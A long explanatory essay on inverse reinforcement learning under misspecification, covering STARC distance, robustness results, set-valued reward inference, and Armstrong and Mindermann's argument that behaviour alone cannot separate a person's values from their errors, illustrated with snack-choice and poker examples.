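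Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance called STARC that can. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each reward function, consider all the versions of it that differ only by potential-based shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Pick the version with the smallest numbers, meaning the shortest when treated as a list of coordinates.
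2. Divide that version by its length, so that its scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the distance between the two results.

For a repeated choice between three snacks, the first step subtracts the average reward. Suppose one person's rewards for fruit, crisps and cake are (2, 1, 0). Subtracting the average gives (1, 0, −1), and dividing by the length gives roughly (0.71, 0, −0.71). A second person with rewards (5, 3, 1) ends up with the same numbers, so the distance between the two is 0. Someone with rewards (0, 1, 2) has the opposite preferences and is at distance 1 from the first person. Someone with rewards (2, 0, 1) also likes fruit best but prefers cake to crisps, and is at distance 0.5. Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, meaning unrelated, although under their formula orthogonal rewards would be 0.71 apart.

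The main argument for STARC is that it bounds the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The loss under the right reward, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the two rewards. If the distance is large, there is always a policy change that improves performance under the wrong reward but does serious harm under the right one. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

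### Which departures the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate first studied misspecification with the two yes-or-no tests. They call a behavioural model robust to a departure if an observer who assumes the model will always infer a reward equivalent to the person's true one from unlimited observations of someone who departs from the model in that way. They also require the model to lead to an equivalent reward when it is correct, which rules out models that succeed only because two errors cancel. Finally, the model must be able to produce whatever policy the person has, since otherwise no reward would fit.

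The table shows the departures that each of the standard models tolerates:

| Assumed model | Ordering of all policies still right | Best policies still right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Only a wrong β | Any departure in which the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often |
| Causal entropy | Only a wrong λ | Some departures, but no simple rule describes them |

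An observer who assumes optimality takes everything the person does to be one of their best options, so a single slip is enough to mislead the observer. The Boltzmann model tolerates slips much better. Suppose someone chooses their favourite snack on 95% of evenings and otherwise picks one of the others at random. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality will correctly identify the favourite, but will conclude that the person likes all the other snacks equally. The observer would also identify the best policy of someone who chooses more carelessly when tired, though they might misjudge how the other policies rank.

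This tolerance ends when an error makes someone choose the worse option more often than the better one. The naive gym member usually goes home instead of exercising, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality will think they prefer to go home. Mistaking one kind of noise for another can have the same effect. The causal-entropy walker would usually turn into the street with three onward routes even if the single route down the other street were slightly better, so an observer who assumed Boltzmann-rationality would wrongly infer that the walker preferred the street with three routes.

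Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the yes-or-no tests with STARC and ask when the inferred reward is within some distance ε of the true one. The Boltzmann model guarantees this only if the person always behaves like a Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward is within ε of theirs. For example, someone with prospect bias who chooses with Boltzmann noise acts on a distorted version of their reward. An observer who ignores the bias will infer the distorted version, so the error is as large as the distortion. A wrong β has no effect because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward, and the same holds for a wrong λ in the causal-entropy model.

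### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate also prove that an error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more from the true reward. This applies to every behavioural model in which shaping leaves the policy unchanged, including all three standard models, as long as the person's actions affect what happens next.

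An example with three places shows why. After work, someone can go straight home, which is worth 0, or go to the gym and then home. Let a be the reward for going to the gym and b the reward for the trip home from there. The person enjoys the gym and doesn't mind the trip, so a = 1 and b = 0. Their discount factor is 0.9. From the person's choices after work, an observer who knows β learns that the gym route is worth 1 more than going straight home. If the observer thinks the discount factor is 0.91, they conclude that

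a + 0.91b = 1

The true rewards satisfy this equation, but so do a = −181 and b = 200. An observer who settles on those numbers will predict the person's choices perfectly. But a helper who combined them with the person's real discount factor of 0.9 would value the gym route at −181 + 0.9 × 200 = −1 and send the person straight home. If the observer had assumed 0.9, they still couldn't have determined a and b, but every solution would have put the gym route ahead by 1.

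The reversal required rewards about 200 times as large as the difference they were meant to explain, and an observer who thought such rewards unlikely would not have chosen them. The closer the assumed discount factor is to the real one, the more extreme the rewards have to be. But the problem is more realistic when benefits are delayed. A benefit ten steps away is worth 35% of its value with a discount factor of 0.9 and 39% with 0.91. That difference could easily matter to someone deciding whether to start a long course of study. Skalse and Abate add that estimates of how people discount vary widely, and that the discount factor is often hard to establish from behaviour afterwards.

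They prove a similar result for the transition function, and illustrate it with someone who wrongly believes that a dry floor is slippery. The person thinks a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. They get −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving along either diagonal, so they expect the step to be worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 and take it. An observer who assumes that the person knows the floor is dry will conclude that they like moving straight right, when they actually dislike it.

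Finally, Skalse and Abate show that no continuous behavioural model is robust to all small changes in the policy. A model is continuous if a small change in reward causes only a small change in policy. With β = 1, someone who prefers fruit to cake by 0.001 takes fruit 50.025% of the time, and someone who prefers cake by 0.001 takes fruit 49.975% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but a tiny error in the model or the data can make one person look like the other. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't solve this, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out and leave only a tiny preference. This seems the least worrying of the negative results for Boltzmann-rational people, because it arises when their choices are nearly random, and few observers would trust a conclusion drawn from such choices.

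### When the error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a reward by one or more parameters θ, such as the location the person wants to reach, and measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of ln(p/q) over the person's actions, where p is an action's real probability and q is its probability under the model. It is 0 when the model is exactly right.

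Even a small error in the assumed model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong when actions vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions of this kind, and however small a divergence is allowed between the model and the person's behaviour, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every state and for every reward, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. Its squared error is more than half of the largest possible value.

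In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ describes their preference, from small numbers near 0 to large ones near 1. The observer sees a single choice, say 0.9, and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to pick numbers in a tiny interval around 0.9 than they would otherwise be. Then 0.9 is also the most likely choice for someone who likes small numbers. If the interval is a trillionth wide, such a person picks a number in it only about once in a thousand choices, so the quirk barely changes their overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues point out how artificial this is, because the quirk has to be exactly where the observer happened to look.

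They then prove that the error stays small under a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ. The condition requires the curve to bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, both for the real person and for the model. Roughly, this means that if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Under this condition,

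average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average on the left is over the data sets the person might produce, and the one on the right is over the states they visit.

The choice between fruit and cake satisfies the condition, as long as neither option becomes almost certain. Let θ be how much better fruit is, with β = 1. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing fruit, so c is about 0.02 if p stays between 2% and 98%. Suppose θ is really 0.53. The Boltzmann model predicts that the person takes fruit 63% of the time, but they take it 70% of the time because the fruit bowl is closer. The observer therefore infers θ = 0.85, a squared error of about 0.10. The divergence is about 0.011, so the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is about 1.1. The bound holds but is loose, and it gets looser as choices become more predictable and c shrinks.

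Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. If the real discount factor is γ and the assumed one is γ′, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ′ − γ| / ((1 − γ′)(1 − γ))

This bound on the divergence goes to zero as the mistake does, which sounds like the opposite of Skalse and Abate's result, but it can be too loose to be useful even when the mistake is small. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the bound is about 8.9. A model that gave all four actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most ln 4, or about 1.4. Real divergences could be much smaller than the bound.

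### Tests on grids and a lunar lander

The experiments are better evidence that small modelling errors are often harmless. Hong and colleagues first simulated agents in three grids. Each grid had a goal with an unknown reward, a waypoint where stopping earned a reward of 1, and lava that could trap the agent. On each move, the agent had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some agents underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too readily, while others discounted the future too much and so preferred the waypoint. In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence between the agent and the assumed model.

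They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning the game.

In a test with people, Hong and colleagues recorded ten players and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the observer a series of behavioural models that mixed a nearly optimal player with the human imitation in different proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the human share grew, and at no point did a small modelling error suddenly make it very large.

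This supports the effort to build better models, but the test conditions were favourable. Each mixture was closer to the truth by design, whereas a psychologist who corrects one bias and overlooks another may get no closer. The observer also had to infer only one number, so large rewards could not cancel out as they could in the gym example, whereas a person's values could involve thousands of numbers.

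### Why the conclusions differ

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best. The assumption excludes the gym example, where infinitely many pairs of a and b fit equally well. It also explains how they can bound the effect of a slightly wrong discount factor when Skalse and Abate can't. They say they assume this to separate misspecification from partial identifiability. The gym example suggests that the two can't always be separated, because there the wrong discount factor made a harmless ambiguity harmful.

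The papers' guarantees also differ. Skalse and Abate call a model robust only if it works for every reward the person might have, whereas Hong and colleagues average over possible data sets and the states the person visits. Skalse and Abate object that the difference between reward parameters is a poor measure of error, for the reasons that led them to STARC, and that it is unclear how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails, and warn that relying on their bound in such a case could lead to a catastrophic mistake that goes unnoticed.

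Skalse and Abate accept that a worst case may be unlikely. If the true reward probably belongs to a set of plausible rewards, and the algorithm picks its answer from that set, then the model only has to be robust within the set. For instance, if the observer knows that a single transition carries all the reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. How much a small mistake matters therefore depends on what the observer already knows about the reward. The observer may already know nearly everything about the position of a landing pad, but much less about someone's wishes for their health, work and family.

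### Good predictions from the wrong preferences

Checking how well a model predicts behaviour may not reveal that it is wrong. Researchers can observe behaviour but never preferences, so an algorithm trained to predict actions can be very accurate and still be wrong about what the person wants.

Suppose someone spends 99 days on a dull task to achieve something on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys dull tasks will correctly predict their behaviour on 99% of the days. Another observer understands the goal but is slightly wrong about how the person plans, and predicts only 97% of the days correctly. Choosing the more accurate observer would mean choosing the one who is wrong about the person's preferences. The mistake would show only if a shortcut to the goal appeared and the person took it instead of carrying on with the task.

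Procrastination can mislead an observer in a similar way. Suppose someone has nine days to write a report, and it is slightly better to finish early. A consistent planner would write it on the first day or not at all. If the person keeps putting it off, an observer who assumes consistency will become increasingly confident that the person doesn't care about the report. If the person then writes it on the last day, the observer has to explain the whole sequence as noise. An observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting would have kept open the possibility that the person cared a lot.

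More data helps only if it contains the relevant information. Many datasets cover a large number of people briefly, so they don't show how any one person's plan develops. An online service may record someone reading course notes every evening, but not the exam they are studying for or the job they hope to get.

A harder case is a heavy smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available, because he denies the health risks or is sure he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in nearly every situation anyone could put him in. A helper who relied on the theory would offer him cigarettes, although he may not value smoking at all. He might instead value it and be mistaken about himself, but better predictions would not settle which is true.

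### Language models with assigned preferences

Testing whether inferred preferences are right requires some independent evidence of what the agent is after. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, obtained such evidence by telling language models what to care about. They wrote 24 descriptions of a person's priorities, 23 of which corresponded to definite target weights, and gave them to three models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Their formula for the value of an outcome is, up to a constant factor,

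θₘ × [(1 − θₐ) × own payoff + θₐ × partner's payoff] − θ_eq × payoff gap + θ_env × environmental benefit

The absolute values of the weights θₘ, θ_eq and θ_env sum to 1, because otherwise their scale couldn't be estimated separately from β. A negative θ_eq means the agent likes inequality. A second set of parameters describes how the agent departs from maximising the value these weights define: how often it looks only one step ahead, how often it acts at random, its tendency to repeat its last action, its discount factor, and β. Abels and colleagues estimated both sets together with Bayesian inference.

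The models played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner. In one they contributed to a public good, in another they tried to prevent a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out. Each model played 500 versions of every game under each description, 100 of them ten times each. The instructions stated the rule the partner followed, which reduced the risk of mistaking a model's false belief about the partner for a preference.

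The researchers varied the games so much because a contribution can come from either generosity or planning ahead. Suppose that each token a player contributes costs them 0.5 overall and gives the partner 0.8, and that the partner copies the player's last contribution. A selfish player who looks ahead will contribute, because a token given now brings back 0.8 in the next round. A selfish player who considers only the current round won't. A generous player may contribute without looking ahead. In the last round, only the generous player still has a reason to contribute.

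Fitting preferences and imperfections together predicted held-out choices better than assuming optimal planning or leaving out some of the imperfections. Models fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. Preferences estimated from 15 separate choice tasks, ten established and five designed for the study, did not consistently predict how the language models played. The inferred weights broadly matched the priorities in the descriptions, but how they differed from the targets depended on the weight, the language model and the game.

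Predicting held-out choices shows that a fitted model captures regular patterns in behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model separates preferences from errors correctly. A low contribution may come from indifference to the partner, impatience or short-sightedness, and Abels and colleagues note that these explanations can substitute for one another. Prediction across games is a harder test, because a habit that resembles generosity in one game may not in another. But an agent could carry its habits and short-sightedness from game to game, so passing this test doesn't confirm that the model has separated them from preferences correctly.

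Comparing the inferred weights with the target weights tests the split directly, although the language models may not have pursued the targets the researchers gave them. If the weights differ, either the language model didn't follow its instructions or the inference went wrong. But it is hard to see how a badly wrong split could have produced weights that match the targets.

### Returning a set of rewards

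An observer can assume only a limit on how much reward someone's errors lose, without modelling how they err. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to several imperfect demonstrators who share the same true reward. The observer specifies a maximum shortfall ε for each demonstrator, and the algorithm keeps every reward function under which no demonstrator exceeds their limit. These requirements are linear inequalities, much like those in Ng and Russell's test for an optimal agent, so the problem remains computationally easy.

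Kim and colleagues scale rewards so that none is negative and they sum to 1. For the person who chose fruit on 70 of 100 evenings, fruit is then worth r and cake 1 − r. If fruit is better, the person's average shortfall is 0.3 × (2r − 1), because they miss out on the difference in reward on 30% of evenings. If cake is better, the shortfall is 0.7 × (1 − 2r). If the average shortfall can be at most ε = 0.1, r must lie between about 0.43 and 0.67. The upper bound rules out a strong preference for fruit, because choosing cake on 30 evenings would then push the average shortfall above 0.1.

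If the observer also watches a friend with the same tastes, who takes fruit 95% of the time and falls short by at most 0.05, the lower end of the range rises to about 0.47. A helper who always bought fruit would fall short by at most 0.14 per evening given only the first person's choices, and by at most 0.05 given both people's. The observer still doesn't know for certain that fruit is better, but they know that buying it can't be a serious mistake.

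Kim and colleagues prove that additional demonstrators can shrink the set of rewards but never enlarge it. They also give two conditions under which the optimal policy is nearly optimal for every reward that remains. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared limits are small. The second is that the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough that every seriously wrong reward would push at least one of them over their limit. This second condition can hold even if no one is close to optimal, but it works only if the limits are close to the real shortfalls.

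Kim and colleagues construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators have an error of fixed size, while the error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small. Maximum-likelihood methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. The constructed cases are worst cases, chosen to make the rival methods fail, but the new method also did better in experiments on a grid and on fine-tuning a language model.

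The limits have to be right. Suppose fruit is really worth 0.6, so that the first person falls short by 0.06 per evening. If the observer declares a limit of 0.03, the range for r becomes roughly 0.48 to 0.55. This range excludes the true value, but because some rewards still fit, the observer can't detect the mistake from the data. Choosing a limit also requires some idea of how much reward a person loses through errors, and that reward is what the observer is trying to find.

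Even with correct limits, the set of rewards that fit always includes the one that makes every option equally good, so the observer needs a further rule to choose a useful reward. If a cautious observer raises the limits, more rewards fit. At ε = 1, the largest shortfall possible on this scale, every reward fits because the observer assumes nothing about how well anyone chooses.

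## Why behaviour alone does not separate values from errors

If an observer assumes nothing about how well a person chooses, every reward function fits that person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this holds even when the observer knows everything the person would ever do. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, even though simplicity often decides between theories that fit the same data.

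### When the observer already knows every choice

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so the observer would learn nothing more by watching for longer. The policy picks one action in each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The observer still has to decompose the policy into the planner and reward function that produced it. A planner and reward function are compatible with the policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function.

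Amin and Singh proved that if an agent chooses perfectly, an observer can remove most of the ambiguity about its values by changing the environment. If the agent can make errors, new environments may not help, because it may make errors in those too.

In a simplified version of the 100 evenings, the person always takes cake when hungry and fruit otherwise. The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy proves this. In the example, it returns the same policy whether the person loves fruit, loves cake or hates both.

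Excluding a planner as contrived because it ignores the reward changes little. Suppose there are four candidate reward functions: fruit is always better, cake is always better, cake is better only when the person is hungry, or cake is better only when they aren't. If there are also four possible policies, and a planner assigns one policy to each reward function, there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For each reward function, 64 of these planners return the observed policy, and 63 remain after excluding the one that always returns it. An observer who considers the remaining planners equally likely will therefore believe the same about the person's tastes after seeing the policy as before.

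In Bayesian terms, the observer needs the probability of the policy given each reward function R, which is

P(policy | R) = Σ P(policy | R, planner) · P(planner)

The sum runs over all planners, so the observer can't compute it without first assigning each planner a probability. The person's behaviour doesn't determine those probabilities.

### At least half of the worst case

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper who doesn't know the reward can't fall back on a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. They use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which is about a robot whose reward signal may be wrong. For example, a household robot might receive a high signal whenever it stands in the shower. If the signal can be wrong in any way, the robot can't tell whether showers are good and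 baking cakes is bad, or the reverse. A person's behaviour is a similar signal of what they want, which the planner may distort.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative. Suppose the helper's policy earns V under R, where the best policy would earn M and the worst m. Under −R, the same policy earns −V, and the best possible is −m. The two shortfalls are

(M − V) + (V − m) = M − m

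The two shortfalls add up to M − m whatever the helper does, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. The worst policy under R has a shortfall of M − m. So if R is the reward function for which M − m is largest, no policy can guarantee a shortfall of less than half the worst possible.

Suppose the snack the person prefers is worth 1 and the other is worth −1. A helper who always buys fruit falls short by 2 per evening if the person prefers cake. A helper who buys each snack half the time falls short by an average of 1 per evening whichever the person prefers, which is half the worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an equivalent example, where all the reward is in one of two places and a cautious agent can do no better than alternate between them.

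The theorem is a worst-case result. A helper who thinks the person is nine times as likely to prefer fruit as not can always buy fruit and expect to fall short by only 0.2 per evening. But the helper has to get those odds from something other than behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues say their theorem is unsurprising, since allowing every possible corruption cuts any connection between the reward signal and the true reward. They take this as a reason to state exactly how the two are related. Some natural-looking restrictions are too weak. In one constructed case, the robot knows that the signal is wrong in at most two places and reasons correctly about which places those might be. With 100 places and rewards of up to 1, it can still settle in a place worth 0.01 when another is worth 1. So even an observer who knew that a person errs in only a few situations, but not which ones, might be badly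 wrong about what that person wants.

### Five explanations of the same snacks

Armstrong and Mindermann next describe three decompositions that fit any policy. They call these degenerate because each puts almost all the information about the person into either the planner or the reward.

- The indifferent planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this account the person wants nothing and simply takes cake when hungry and fruit otherwise.
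- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The person wants to do exactly what they do, and never fails.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

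A fourth construction negates both the planner and the reward function in any decomposition that fits the behaviour. Given any reward function, the negated planner does what the original planner would do given the negative of that function, so negating both leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Suppose the sensible explanation is that the person always values fruit more but grabs the cake when hungry. The planner then takes cake on hungry evenings whatever the reward function is, and takes the snack with the higher reward on other evenings. The negative of this planner also takes cake on hungry evenings, but takes the snack with the lower reward on the others. If we pair it with a reward function that favours cake, the person still takes fruit when they aren't hungry, but now because they choose badly.

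All five explanations predict every choice correctly, but someone who shops for this person would draw different conclusions from them:

| Planner | Reward | What a helper would provide when the person is hungry | And otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Zero | Anything | Anything |
| Greedy | For whatever they do | Cake | Fruit |
| Anti-greedy | Against whatever they do | Fruit | Cake |
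| Gives in when hungry | Fruit is better | Fruit | Fruit |
| The negative of that planner | Cake is better | Cake | Cake |

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right one

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and people usually dismiss contrived explanations by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories deserve more credence. Theorems showing that learning is impossible without assumptions often stop applying once the learner favours simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether an observer who favours simple decompositions would find the right one.

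They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million 9s in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because the program would have to contain the digits.

The shortest program for a degenerate pair can't be much longer than the one for the simplest pair that fits the policy, because the degenerate pair can always be built from the simplest one. Suppose the simplest pair's program is a million bits long. A few more bits of instructions apply its planner to its reward, which gives the policy. A few more turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores the reward and returns this policy, paired with a reward of zero. If the extra instructions take 100 bits in total, the degenerate pair needs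 at most 1,000,100 bits.

The same reasoning applies to negation. Adding two minus signs turns any pair into its negative, and adding them again restores the original, so the two programs differ in length by at most the few bits needed to write the signs. Whatever the right reward function is, there is an equally accurate explanation of nearly the same complexity that uses its exact opposite.

These results depend on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the single character 0 means the sensible decomposition and every other pair takes billions of characters to write. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by calling a language reasonable if the conversions above add at most c bits, for some c that seems suitably small. Ordinary languages probably qualify, since finding the best of several actions takes little more than a loop and a comparison. Nobody has a general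 definition of a reasonable language, but this weakness seems minor, because anyone designing a language to make the right decomposition short would already have to know that decomposition.

The size of c matters more, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit makes a hypothesis half as probable. If negating a pair adds 10 bits, the original is about 1,000 times as probable as its negative. The theorem shows that this advantage can't exceed a fixed factor and that the wrong pair may have it. How the language expresses planning determines whether the sensible planner or its negative needs the extra minus sign.

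### Whether the right decomposition is more complex

Armstrong and Mindermann prove everything up to this point, given a reasonable language. They then conjecture that the sensible decomposition, the one that matches human judgments about when people are irrational, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and anyone with such a definition could use it to find the right reward directly.

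The conjecture matters because the theorems alone do not rule out that the sensible pair is the simplest. Every degenerate pair contains the policy, and the shortest way to specify the policy might be to describe what the person wants and how they plan, then compute the result. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly more complex than the sensible pair, and an observer who always picked the shortest explanation would be right.

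One of their arguments against this is that a sensible decomposition contains a lot of information about bias. For example, Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible decomposition would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and each product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In effect, it specifies the person's shortfall in every situation. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because the shortfall is zero everywhere with the indifferent and greedy planners, and as large as possible at every step with the anti-greedy planner.

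This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the person's policy is complex too, and we still need to know which is more complex. An explanation can supply extra information without being longer than what it explains. A program that calculates the first million digits of π is far shorter than a list of those digits, even though it also gives a method for finding the next million.

A better argument is that people disagree about which decompositions are sensible. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Their participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can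 even change how people describe their own values. If one policy has many decompositions that someone would find sensible, choosing one takes information that the policy doesn't contain, and the shortest would match the one we endorse only by coincidence.

The paper's last argument is that people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour. The paper calls this indicative rather than conclusive, and it seems the weakest of the three arguments. Most of those people weren't looking for short programs. Physicists haven't found a complete theory of physics either, and few would take that as evidence that physics isn't simple.

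Reviewers raised some of these doubts before the paper appeared. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published their reports on an earlier draft under the paper's title. One reviewer objected that the draft assumed the complexity of the true decomposition without justifying it, that the results would mean little if the constant c in them were large, and that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the half-of-worst-case bound. After reading Armstrong and Mindermann's reply, the reviewer found their case for the complexity assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still advised them to emphasise simplicity. The final version credits the bound to Everitt and colleagues but gives no figure for c.

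Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment on humans. That is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but no experiment could affect the theorems. The same reviewer noted that existing methods often perform well enough in practice despite the known ambiguity. They do, but they all assume a particular kind of planner.

### Other ways to measure simplicity

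An observer could count a program's running time as well as its length. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this doesn't affect the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner would be slower if it had to compare the rewards of all the actions, because computing each reward means running the policy again. But if it has access to the program that computes the reward, it can detect this kind of reward and run the policy just once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof.

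Requiring a simple reward function or a simple planner doesn't help either, since no reward function is simpler than a reward of zero and the greedy planner is about as simple as planners get. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For instance, one could explain the hungry evenings with the indifferent planner and a reward of zero, and the other evenings with the greedy planner and a reward for whatever the person does.

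In a note on Armstrong's earlier essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, the editor points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't clearly extend to all the techniques machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models. The editor thinks the argument suggests those techniques would fail too, which seems about right.

### A few obvious constraints

The theorems assume that the observer knows nothing about the planner, but people always know something about how other people plan. The most persistent objection in the discussion of Armstrong's essay was that a few obvious facts rule out the absurd decompositions. One reader described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this choice alone was reason enough to discard the negated rewards, under which he would have wanted to be stabbed, and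 the zero reward, under which he would not have cared.

Armstrong replied that it is easy to reject any particular reward function. Assuming that people have preferences, and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational, already rules out the degenerate pairs. But many other wrong reward functions are also simpler than the right one, and each new constraint fails to exclude some of them. He expects that an observer who adds enough constraints to exclude them all will have written out the right reward function by hand.

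The reader answered that a constraint can exclude many reward functions at once, and that a moderate number of examples might leave few harmful ones. Armstrong said he would need to see the constraints written down, and suspected they would look harder the more explicit they became. He hasn't shown that a short list of constraints must fail, and nobody in the discussion produced one that works.

Another reader proposed two conditions for separating values from errors: people must be much better than random at getting what they want, and their planner must be quick to compute. He then noticed that these conditions tend to select simple things that are useful for many goals, instead of the goals themselves. An observer of the hungry snacker, for example, might conclude that the person wants money in their pocket, since they reliably keep some there and it pays for both snacks. The first condition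 could also be false. People's actions might, for reasons nobody yet understands, be making the future worse than random behaviour would. An observer who assumed that people were good at getting what they want would then conclude that they want the worse future.

An assumption that makes inference possible may still not be true of people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume Boltzmann-rationality for their stronger results, but they acknowledge that it doesn't capture human limits, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the exact value of every action.

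In the same discussion, Armstrong said he didn't want to abandon IRL. He saw the theorem as an obstacle and was trying to get around it with what he and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values or errors that can't be inferred from observation.

### Looking inside the agent

The theorems are about policies, and two agents with the same policy can work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker example. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

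Alice may call because she wants Bob's money and has worked out from the cards that she is very likely to win. Or she may call because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and is convinced by his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read it. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half.

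This only works if we know what the program's variables stand for. A variable named "chance of winning" might hold something else, and the human brain has no named variables. We could also watch Alice on a night when she has seen Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually settle the question in practice, but they think that is because we rely on so many assumptions about people when we interpret what she does.

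Even a complete, readable program can fail to determine an agent's reward. Armstrong's essay describes an agent whose whole program is to press button 0 until someone else presses button X, then press button 1 until someone presses X again, then return to button 0, and so on. Perhaps the agent wants to press button 0, and X forces it to do something else, as brain surgery might. Perhaps it wants to press button 1, and X frees it from a constraint. Or perhaps X changes which button it enjoys, and it is always doing what it wants.

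One reader objected that the example leaves out everything that would decide the matter in a real organism. If pressing X reduced the agent's evolutionary fitness, for example, that would be a reason to say X had damaged the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the similar idea of treating biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. They reject it because it assumes that people roughly aim to maximise their evolutionary fitness, and the use of contraception shows that they don't.

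The button agent is so simple that it may not want anything. It is weak evidence that human values would be just as undetermined if we fully understood the human brain, because a brain contains much more that could indicate what a person values, such as what they feel when they get what they were after. The theorems don't cover such evidence.

### Angels and general relativity

Philosophers of science have long known that different theories can fit the same data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay to the paper, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity. We can dismiss the angels because they make the theory more complicated, but it would hardly matter if we didn't, since an engineer who believed in them would build the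 same satellites.

Compatible decompositions also make identical predictions, so further observation never changes their relative probability. This doesn't matter to the engineer, who only wants to predict what will happen, but it matters to a helper who wants to give people what they value. In the discussion of the essay, one reader gave the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. An AI system might infer that they would rather drink less but can't wake up without it, and help them cut down. Another system might observe that people who try heroin go on to want more, and infer that everyone who hasn't tried it is making a mistake. Both theories can fit all the behaviour if each is paired with a suitable account of human irrationality.

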